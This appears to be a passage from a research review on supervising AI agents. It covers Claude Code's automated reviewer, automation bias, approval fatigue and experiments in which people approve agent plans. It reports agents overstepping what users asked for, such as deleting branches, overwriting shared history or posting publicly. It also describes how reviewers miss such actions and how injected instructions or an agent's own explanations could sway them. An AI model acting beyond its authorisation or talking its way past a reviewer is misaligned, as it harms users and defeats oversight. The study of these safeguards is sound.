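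Two studies led by Sulmasy found that surrogates made better predictions when they had talked with the patient. In the first, of 50 pairs, discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In the second, of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were almost twice as high if the patient and surrogate had discussed end-of-life care in detail. These are correlations, and pairs who talk in detail may understand each other better anyway. In a third study, of 60 pairs, Matheis-Kraft had some surrogates listen while the patient discussed their values with a member of the research team. Those surrogates made better predictions than those who had not listened.

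Two analyses by Moorman of a survey with 2,750 pairs conflict with this finding. Surrogates were less often unsure if the patient had discussed their preferences, but they were wrong just as often. The results may differ from those of Sulmasy's second study because of what the conversations covered, since a general talk about dying need not mention feeding tubes. Likewise, an agent doesn't learn the consultant's preferences about driving at night by discussing hotels.

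An experiment by Volandes supports the same conclusion. Surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia all correctly predicted the choice of the person they represented, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The experiment had only 14 pairs and offered few options, so its estimate of the effect's size is unreliable. But the result suggests that some errors come from a vague idea of the situation rather than ignorance of the person.

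### AI judges with a description of the person

A relative has known the person for years, but an AI reviewer may have only a written profile. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested what a model could infer from such a profile. They gave GPT-4, then among the strongest models, a description of a real survey respondent and asked which of two answers that person had given. For 300 questions, they also gave the task to three human judges per question and took the majority answer.

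GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time and the human judges 63.3%. GPT-4 got 79.2% right on the 48 questions where it reported high certainty, and the humans got 71.4% right on the 42 where they felt sure. For the great majority of questions, neither had much useful information. Dong and colleagues blame the descriptions, which often lack the relevant fact. For example, a judge can infer little about what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor. On another set of questions, where the description practically contained the answer, GPT-4 scored almost 95%.

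GPT-4 is now old, and later work has given models much more than a profile. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose one, the other or neither. They then explained their choices aloud while watching a replay of their own work. A model predicted an annotator's next choice from up to eight of that person's earlier choices and the explanations for them.

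Personal information improved the model's predictions. With the recommended setup, the model was right 58% of the time when annotators judged which reply was less harmful and 56% when they judged which was more helpful. Without personal information, the same model scored 48% and 50%, and random guessing would give 33%. Examples from the person whose judgment was being predicted also worked better than examples from someone else, by about three to four percentage points. Explanations helped most, but records of clicks and reading time often made predictions worse.

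However, the method did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts the answer a person gives most often. On about a fifth of the items, the annotator disagreed with the majority. A judge that follows the majority gets all of these wrong, and PERSONAJUDGE got about 36% of them right, little better than a random guess among three answers. These items most resemble the consultant's flight, where the person also differs from the majority.

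He and colleagues used models that newer ones have since outperformed, and they did not test how often annotators would repeat their own choices. An annotator might choose differently on another day, so the highest achievable accuracy may be well below 100%.

### Predicting what a person will approve

Permission decisions may be easier to predict than opinions, because people tend to treat similar requests alike. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people which personal data an AI assistant could share with tools such as a travel booking service. They built a model that predicts a person's answer from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% with no record of the person's decisions, and about 11 points higher with a history of one to four requests.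 The model's high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but it could not make one for many of the decisions.

For every tool in the study, participants allowed more than 70% of the requests for data that the task needed, so always predicting "yes" would also score well on those requests.

The larger difficulty is that people may approve things they do not want. Wu and colleagues deliberately included requests for data that the tool did not need. When participants mistakenly thought this data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A model trained on these decisions will correctly predict that they would agree again, but it will then repeat their habit of approving without scrutiny, when a useful reviewer would have stopped them.

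Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, distinguishes what a task authorises from what a person wants. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task. For 44 participants, an AI model had screened every action based on the task, the preceding events and a description of the action. The model flagged all 7, along with 3 that the task required, and the participant decided whether to allow the flagged actions.

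So a third party can recognise when nobody asked for an action. But the participants approved 46% of the actions beyond the task. In this group, 84% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, 50% let it buy travel insurance for $12, and 30% let it post publicly that they were travelling. They all had the same task, so a reviewer could not have used it to work out which half wanted the insurance. Some of these approvals may have been careless, since no real money was at stake and the session took about 11 minutes. Even so, a reviewer that blocked all seven actions would have overruled many people who were content with them.

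### Consent on record

A reviewer's task changes when the requester's permission is in writing. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of cases in which an agent attempts the same operation, such as a refund, once with valid permission and once without. For example, the person who delegated the task may have withdrawn permission in one case but not in the other. A reviewer that always allows or always blocks refunds gets half the cases wrong.

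Two of the eight AI reviewers tested were right in all 160 cases. The other six made different kinds of mistakes. One let through 58 of the 80 forbidden operations, and a model that screens for harmful content let through 72, because an unauthorized refund looks as harmless as an authorized one. On 1,215 further requests with more formal access rules, the best reviewer was right 99.1% of the time.

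Third-party review can thus be close to perfect if the reviewer is good and the evidence of consent is complete. This result covers what the agent is allowed to do, not whether the requester will like it, but the same reasoning would apply to a written preference, such as a calendar note about night driving.

Adding reviewers does not make up for a lack of such evidence. When Jing and colleagues required a second model to agree with the best one, the second model removed one wrong approval but also rejected 171 requests that the rules allowed.

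### The automated reviewer in Claude Code

Users of coding agents rarely leave a formal record of consent. They type short instructions, and the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode has to infer from these what the user has authorised. The reviewer does not check file reads or edits to files inside the project, but it checks most other actions, such as running commands, sending web requests and changing files elsewhere.

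The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the results of the agent's tool calls, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Without this information, if a user says "cancel my job", for example, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job it tries to delete or invented it.

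Review has two stages. In the first, a model is told to block when in doubt and answers only "block" or "allow". If it blocks, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. The second stage is meant to allow harmless actions that the first one blocked.

Under the rules for reading consent, an action is not authorised just because it relates to the user's goal. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction, and "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

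Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user wanted. Employees had refused the overeager actions at the time, or someone had flagged them later.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

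The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, which may include many requester-dependent failures.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger, such as deleting something or overwriting a project's shared history, but had wrongly treated something the user said as consent. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent to the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

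Anthropic also tried a variant of the reviewer that saw only the agent's actions, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest overeager actions of any variant, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. Without the request, it could judge how dangerous an action was but not whether anyone wanted it. Giving the reviewer everything, including the agent's explanations and tool results, made it worse at catching overeager actions.

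Miss rates depend heavily on the test. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing with a miss rate as high as 81%, in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the reviewer's scope. By contrast, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the reviewer caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers who approved commands by hand. The reviewer also improved when Anthropic gave it more facts that any reviewer can find on the user's computer, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

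### Blocking without knowing the wish

A reviewer may be able to prevent serious harm without knowing what the requester wants. It can block any irreversible action that the requester has not clearly authorised, such as deleting branches from a shared server after a vague request to clean up.

A mistaken block usually does little harm. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reviewer's reason for blocking an action and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, whatever the user says. Users who want to take such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

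This is a strong argument for third-party review. In the formula for when a review is worth doing, a third-party reviewer reduces the harm a bad plan can do, even without learning why the plan is bad. The remaining harm is small enough for the requester to fix later.

The argument depends on two judgements, whether an action is irreversible and whether the requester has authorised it. The reviewer's misses in Claude Code show that it can misjudge authorisation even when it judges irreversibility correctly. Many unwanted plans also pass both tests. The consultant wrote "Book my trip", which clearly authorises buying a flight, so the 20:05 ticket could go through even if it is non-refundable. A stricter reviewer could hold every non-refundable purchase until the consultant confirms it, but its confirmation request would still have to show the landing time.

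Other plans are harmless but unwanted, such as writing a report for the wrong readers or reorganising a program in a way its owner dislikes. Claude Code allows edits inside a project without review because users can inspect and reverse them afterwards, but this works only if the user notices the problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners cared whether an action was allowed, but also whether it matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

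Omissions are even harder for a reviewer that works by blocking actions. When the agent passed over the 17:40 flight to save £60, it took no action that anyone could have blocked.

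## Experiments on automation bias and repeated approval

If no outside reviewer knows about the consultant's eyesight, only the consultant can reject the 20:05 flight, and to do so they must notice its arrival time. In the models of when to ask, approval is more valuable when the requester has a higher detection rate, which is the share of bad plans that the requester stops. Psychologists and security researchers have measured similar rates for other kinds of proposals and found two different reasons why they are low.

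Automation bias leads people to trust a proposal because a machine made it, and it can make even the first approval an agent asks for unreliable. Approval fatigue builds up only as requests repeat. A consultant who books one trip a year has to worry mainly about automation bias, while a programmer who answers a hundred permission prompts a day has to worry about both.

### A faulty aid in a flight simulator

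Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6 occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught all 12 errors by glancing at the instruments.

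Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18 because they had to watch the instruments anyway. Commission errors were even more common than these omission errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, and 23% followed all 6.

The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. A good agent may likewise give the requester better plans on average while making the requester less likely to catch the bad ones.

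The students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But the more they felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, the more errors they made. People can therefore show automation bias without trusting a machine too much, if they regard checking as the machine's job.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did training students that they must check each instruction. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 but had no effect on omissions. That makes sense, because people can check a wrong instruction, but a missing announcement gives them no cue to check anything.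 The consultant likewise gets no cue when a plan doesn't mention the 17:40 flight.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found automation bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams. It concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. It also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as happened in the simulator and as happens when someone approves a plan between meetings.

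### Wrong advice from language models

The simulator's aid issued short commands, but a language model can explain its recommendation, answer objections and sound confident. Several recent experiments have tested how people respond when such a model is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases,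 so the difference on the cases with faulty advice was probably nearer 28 points.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants solved reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

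Shaw and Nave report the gap between right and wrong advice as a Cohen's h of 0.81. This statistic compares two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even after it had misled them.

Following advice is usually sensible, so experiments on excessive trust need advice that people would do better to ignore. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The study's AI model was nearly always wrong about these details. Participants could answer "I don't know" to any question.

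In one of the experiments, only some of the 812 participants had money at stake. Among those who didn't, people without AI declined to answer 17% of the questions, got 28% right, and had an average confidence of 29.6 points. People who could ask the model declined 1%, got 10% right, and had an average confidence of 75.9 points. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

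When requesters approve a plan, they also decide whether they know enough to judge it, and these results suggest that a fluent proposal can make people feel they do. However, someone who has forgotten a film has little to compare the advice with, while the consultant remembers the eye operation well.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined whether people learn from a model's mistakes. In their first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. After each discussion, the student gave a final answer and then saw the correct one.

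When the model had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, students still adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time, compared with 95% when it had been right all four times. Students had been especially unsure about the fifth question, which made them easier to persuade. Across all questions where student and model disagreed, each extra 10 points of initial confidence reduced the odds of persuasion by about 11%.

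Students in that experiment could see that the model had been wrong. In the experiments without feedback, people followed a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time, so consistently bad advice did not make people less likely to follow it. Requesters often get little feedback too. The consultant will discover the problem with the 20:05 flight on the drive home, weeks after approving it, and may never find out that there was a 17:40 flight.

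Only one of these comparisons bears directly on whether people defer to a machine because it is a machine. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, but the models may have argued better. The students in the first experiment had heard only that they would talk to "an advisor", and the model still persuaded them on 79% of the final questions. A requester could therefore approve an agent's plan because the agent gave persuasive reasons, without having any special respect for machines.

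### Warnings that people stop seeing

Repeated requests can reduce people's attention without persuading them of anything. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, observed it by showing people computer security warnings during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time participants saw a warning and kept falling with further showings.

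A drop in brain activity is not necessarily a problem. According to Fox School of Business (2017), Kirwan thinks the brain has no reason to devote full resources to everything it sees. Someone who recognises a familiar warning may process it with less effort and still respond correctly, so researchers have to look at what people do to find out whether habituation does harm.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined during the week, although it partly recovered between days. In a separate field experiment, people downloaded Android apps and had to respond to each app's permission warning. Over three weeks, they heeded the warnings less and less.

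The same researchers designed polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown. *From Warning to Wallpaper* describes a test of 25 people in a scanner and another of 80 people on their own computers, in which the researchers measured attention by mouse cursor movement. People habituated less to the changing warnings in both tests. In the three-week field experiment, Vance and colleagues found that adherence declined much more slowly with changing warnings and was still high at the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the gain in attention and adherence at 20 percent.

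These experiments give good evidence that repetition alone lowers attention, since people who saw a changing design under otherwise similar conditions did better. An agent's permission prompts resemble the ordinary warnings because the box and buttons stay the same even when the command changes. Varying the box might get a programmer to look at the command again, but it wouldn't show what the command does or add a landing time to the consultant's plan. The recovery between workdays also suggests that the fiftieth request in one sitting will get less attention than the first the next morning.

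### A planted command among routine prompts

Anthropic measured how well people catch a dangerous action during ordinary coding work, and published the results in August 2026 when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment and answer its permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what.

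Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, from which one can work out the full comparison:

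| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance alone can hardly explain the gap. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Together with the automated reviewer, they would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the reviewer alone. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through, whereas the testers stopped almost 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the reviewer let through seem to have been harder for people to spot as well.

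Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but it may have other causes too. Testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group, or whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. A stronger test would randomly assign people to see the command as their fifth or sixtieth prompt.

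Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the failures. Only 17% of testers who saw the command early in the session stopped it. If all the testers had matched that rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands and approved 874 instead of 910.

Some participants may have already had a habit of approving such prompts at work. Others may have trusted Claude, not understood the command, or thought that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Their expertise is also uncertain. Anthropic's text describes them as professional testers, while its chart caption, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, calls them paid developers.

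Anthropic also gives no figure for harmless commands that testers refused, so the study shows how often they missed the dangerous command but not how well they told good commands from bad ones. A tester who refused every prompt would have caught the dangerous command and got no work done. The automated reviewer probably did not reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, because it rarely blocked harmless actions in Anthropic's test on its employees' sessions.

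### A game with 409,000 decisions

A public browser game collected far more decisions under much less controlled conditions. Players supervise a coding agent and approve or deny its commands against the clock. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's creator reports statistics from more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

The average player missed about one threat in three. Players caught every threat in 35% of cases, but some did so by blocking nearly everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt.

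How often players missed a threat depended on its type:

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Adding a scheduled task to the system | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

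The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", usually a harmless tool for inspecting a program's size. In the game, the script also sent data to an outside server, and the agent's log showed this just above the prompt. Two other commands also hid a threat behind a familiar name. Players missed these three commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the game's other attempts to send data out or run outside code.

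A plan can hide a problem in the same way. "Return flight, evening of 14 May" sounds as ordinary as "analyze". Moving the landing time to a separate log would help only people who read it.

Despite its size, the game is weaker evidence than Anthropic's study. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in real work, and players knew their job was to find them. Someone who expects threats will look harder than someone who expects none. This probably helps explain why players missed a third of the threats while Anthropic's testers missed 86%, although the commands and the people also differed.

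The players chose to play, many after reading about the game on a forum for programmers, and one person could play several times. They had no files to lose or work to finish. More plays reduce random error but don't fix these problems.

The game is particularly poor evidence on fatigue. Players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands and then more towards the end, but they were also playing against a time limit and could reach a few more commands by reading less. Scalex.dev acknowledges both the effect of the time limit and the unrealistic share of threats.

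Unlike Anthropic's study, the game also measured false alarms, and it showed that people can miss many threats and still interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Players blocked the deletion of a project's build output 45% of the time, although developers routinely delete it before rebuilding a program. They also blocked a switch to an internal source of software packages 59% of the time.

### Attention and private knowledge

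Both the study and the game relied on commands that the experimenter could label as dangerous in advance, such as sending passwords to a stranger, which is bad for almost anyone. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no half-finished file that they alone wanted to keep and no unstated plans for the program. The results therefore mainly measure whether people read a request and recognise a general danger, not whether they use what only they know.

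To see what carries over to requester-dependent failures, one can split the detection rate into three parts:

detection rate = chance that the plan shows the relevant detail × chance that the requester reads it × chance that the requester then sees the problem

A clearly dangerous command is designed to include the relevant detail. If most testers knew enough to recognise the danger, the low detection rate mostly reflects the second factor. For the consultant, all three factors are uncertain. The plan may leave out the landing time. If the plan includes it and the consultant reads it, they may think of the drive home at once, so the third factor could well be higher than for a programmer puzzling over an unfamiliar command. It could also be close to zero if the consultant has not yet realised that getting home for dinner matters.

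The testers' 13.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often requesters catch faults that only they can see. It is still a reason for concern, because private knowledge cannot help someone who never reads the plan. People may also pay different amounts of attention to single commands and whole plans. In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject individual commands.

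The automated reviewer's 89% does not carry over either. It could recognise the planted commands from general knowledge and the facts it had about the session, but it has no such way to recognise a flight that is wrong only for this consultant. In the earlier travel office example, careful review by others raised the expected value from 2 to 5, and the remaining 3 depended on a wish the requester had told nobody about. A requester who caught 13.6% of those remaining faults would add about 0.4, a small gain that the automated reviewer could not provide.

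One command in the game comes closer to a requester-dependent failure. It displayed the contents of a settings file in the user's home folder, and players approved it 45.9% of the time. Some programmers keep passwords in that file, so whether the command is safe depends on what the user's own file contains, but the game counted it as a threat for everyone. A player who approved it may have been careless, or may have correctly remembered that their file held no secrets.

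### Whether having a stake helps

Real requesters with a deadline have more at stake than paid testers in both the quality of the work and its speed. They might do better than testers at reviewing plans, because they have to live with any mistakes and know their own projects well enough to have a better idea of what to look for. But wanting the job done may also lead them to approve plans too readily. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that software practitioners who keep clicking "allow" may be doing so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and mentions delivery pressure as one cause.

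Experiments suggest that financial stakes raise detection somewhat. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment where a reminder of the stakes preceded every question, these participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those with no money at stake. They got 16% of the answers right instead of 11%. But people without AI got 27% or 28% right, whether or not they were paid for accuracy, so the incentive recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost with AI.

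In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and found out immediately whether each answer was right. That half rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. This is a larger improvement, but the bonus may explain only part of it, because Jones and colleagues found that feedback alone makes a big difference. A requester approving an agent's plan has a stake in the result but doesn't get immediate feedback.

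Ten or twenty cents is also a small sum, and a programmer might take more care over a customer database. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a pattern that fits this idea. Nine of the studies it covered found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found none had all tested experts on tasks from their own field.

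Expertise and having a stake went together in those studies, so the survey can't separate their effects. Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Long experience reduced the loss, but no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

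*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to depend on, and a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers suggests that the source of that accountability matters. Making some airline pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The second finding is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel responsible.

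If the link is causal, requesters should have an advantage over hired testers, since the consultant already knows that the 20:05 flight would spoil their own evening. None of these experiments tests this directly by having people review the same kind of proposal for themselves and for someone else. Researchers who try it should record what people check instead of asking them afterwards, because the pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never appeared.

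## Experiments in which people approve or correct agent plans

Anthropic's testers and the players of the browser game judged one command at a time. An agent's plan covers a whole task, and the requester can usually rewrite it as well as accept or refuse it. Four recent experiments measured the effect of having people review such plans or follow an agent's work in stages.

### Editing a plan before the agent starts

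*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 online workers to complete six everyday tasks with an agent. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment or a flight search. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved.

About half the participants could edit the plan, and the rest had to use it as it was. In each half, some participants checked every action, while others let the agent run by itself. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

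Participants with editing rights could rewrite, add or delete a step, or split one step into two. Those who checked actions could approve an action, send the agent a comment and have it try again, or pick a different action and fill in the details themselves. Everyone earned a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

Three of the agent's original plans were perfect and three had faults. The table shows how often each group ended up with the correct result:

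| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Faulty | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Faulty | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Faulty | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | Perfect | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Perfect | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Perfect | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
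| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages are not statistically significant. Editing helped with the currency exchange, where the request was to buy euros and also to sell dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, and the agent always left one out because it performed only one action per step. Participants could fix this by splitting the step with a button on the screen, and a tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but only 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan got both transactions done.

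Editing lowered the quality of the alarm plan from 5 out of 5 to an average of 4.3 in the group that only edited and 4.8 in the group that did both. Plan quality also fell for the flights, the trip to Japan and the television repair.

Some of this decline was inevitable, because edits could not raise a score that was already perfect. Of the 121 participants who could change plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some participants complained that the plans were far too detailed, but the agent needed details such as times and account numbers to fill in its actions, so removing them could make a plan worse. Participants also couldn't see which action the agent would derive from a step, which made it hard to predict what an edit would do. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step.

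### Plans that looked right

For every plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The researchers called this trust calibrated if a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a faulty one. In all four groups, trust was calibrated about half the time, the rate expected from random guessing.

The two groups that could not edit the plans give the clearest evidence, because everyone in them judged the same plans. Averaged over the tasks, they distrusted the faulty plans about 13% of the time, and the perfect plans at about the same rate. In the off-switch game, a person who approves good and bad plans equally often adds nothing to what the agent could achieve alone.

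That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the credit card plan counted as faulty but still led to the right result in 78% of the fully automatic runs. Many people who trusted it were therefore right about the outcome. The currency plan is a better test because it could never succeed as written, and only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted it.

He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they were plausible, with a clear, logical structure that covered most of what the task required. One participant found the planning hard and mostly left the plans alone because they looked fine. The fault in the currency plan was also hard to see because participants had to think about how the agent would read the plan, and knowing exactly what they wanted to buy and sell didn't help with that.

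Taking part in planning also increased participants' mental effort, time pressure and frustration. People who edited plans or checked actions were less confident than those who did neither. They were no better at telling good plans from bad ones, so their lower confidence did not reflect better judgement.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already outdated when the study appeared. It failed in about a third of cases even with a perfect plan, so the success rates in the table are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The findings about people should apply better to newer models, whose plans look at least as convincing. More of those plans are also good, so fewer need fixing and editing is more likely to make them worse.

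### Checking the work in stages

The trip to Japan shows a limit of plan approval. The plan was perfect, but when the agent had to choose between several itineraries, it usually took one that did not match the request. Participants who checked actions could see this happen, and their success rate was 22% to 23%, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. He and colleagues conclude that involvement during execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning. The evidence is thin, though, because the trip was the only task where checking actions significantly improved the result, and most participants who checked still ended up with the wrong itinerary.

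Checking the agent's actions also failed to help with the currency exchange, where editing the plan had helped. Participants who noticed a missing transaction while the agent was working could no longer add a step. He et al. therefore recommend letting people change the plan during execution.

Few people want to approve every action of an agent that takes thirty steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for a schedule of checks between approving every action and checking only the final result. They first watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks each. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One of them thought they could have explained what they meant if the agent had stopped earlier.

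When something went wrong, people usually followed the same cycle:

1. They confirmed, by comparing the latest screen with what they expected.
2. If it looked wrong, they diagnosed the error by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one.
3. They corrected the agent by telling it what to change.
4. They waited while the agent redid everything from that step onwards.

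Late checks make the second and fourth stages longer, while frequent checks mean going through the first stage more often.

### A model for placing checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues modeled this cycle to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. The model assumes that every step is clearly right or wrong, that one error invalidates everything after it, and that the user searches in order from the last step they verified. It also treats all steps before a verified step as correct.

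The full model allows different values for every step and takes into account that redone steps can fail again. The trade-off is easier to see if all steps are alike, redone work comes out right, and one ignores the time needed to type a correction. Let p be the chance that a step is right, c the time to confirm at a checkpoint, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and r the time the agent takes to redo one step. If the user checks after n steps and m is the first wrong step, the expected time spent on checking and repair is:

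E(n) = c + Σ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) × [m × d + (n − m + 1) × r], summed over m = 1 to n

Suppose a user checks an agent's work only at the end of a four-step task. Confirming takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 seconds and redoing one takes 20, and each step is right 90% of the time. The first step is wrong with probability 0.1, in which case the user spends 5 seconds inspecting it and waits 80 seconds for the agent to redo all four steps. The first error is in the fourth step with probability of about 0.07, and it takes 20 seconds to find and 20 to redo. Weighting the time for each of the four possible first errors by its probability, then adding the 5 seconds for confirming, gives an average of 27.2 seconds.

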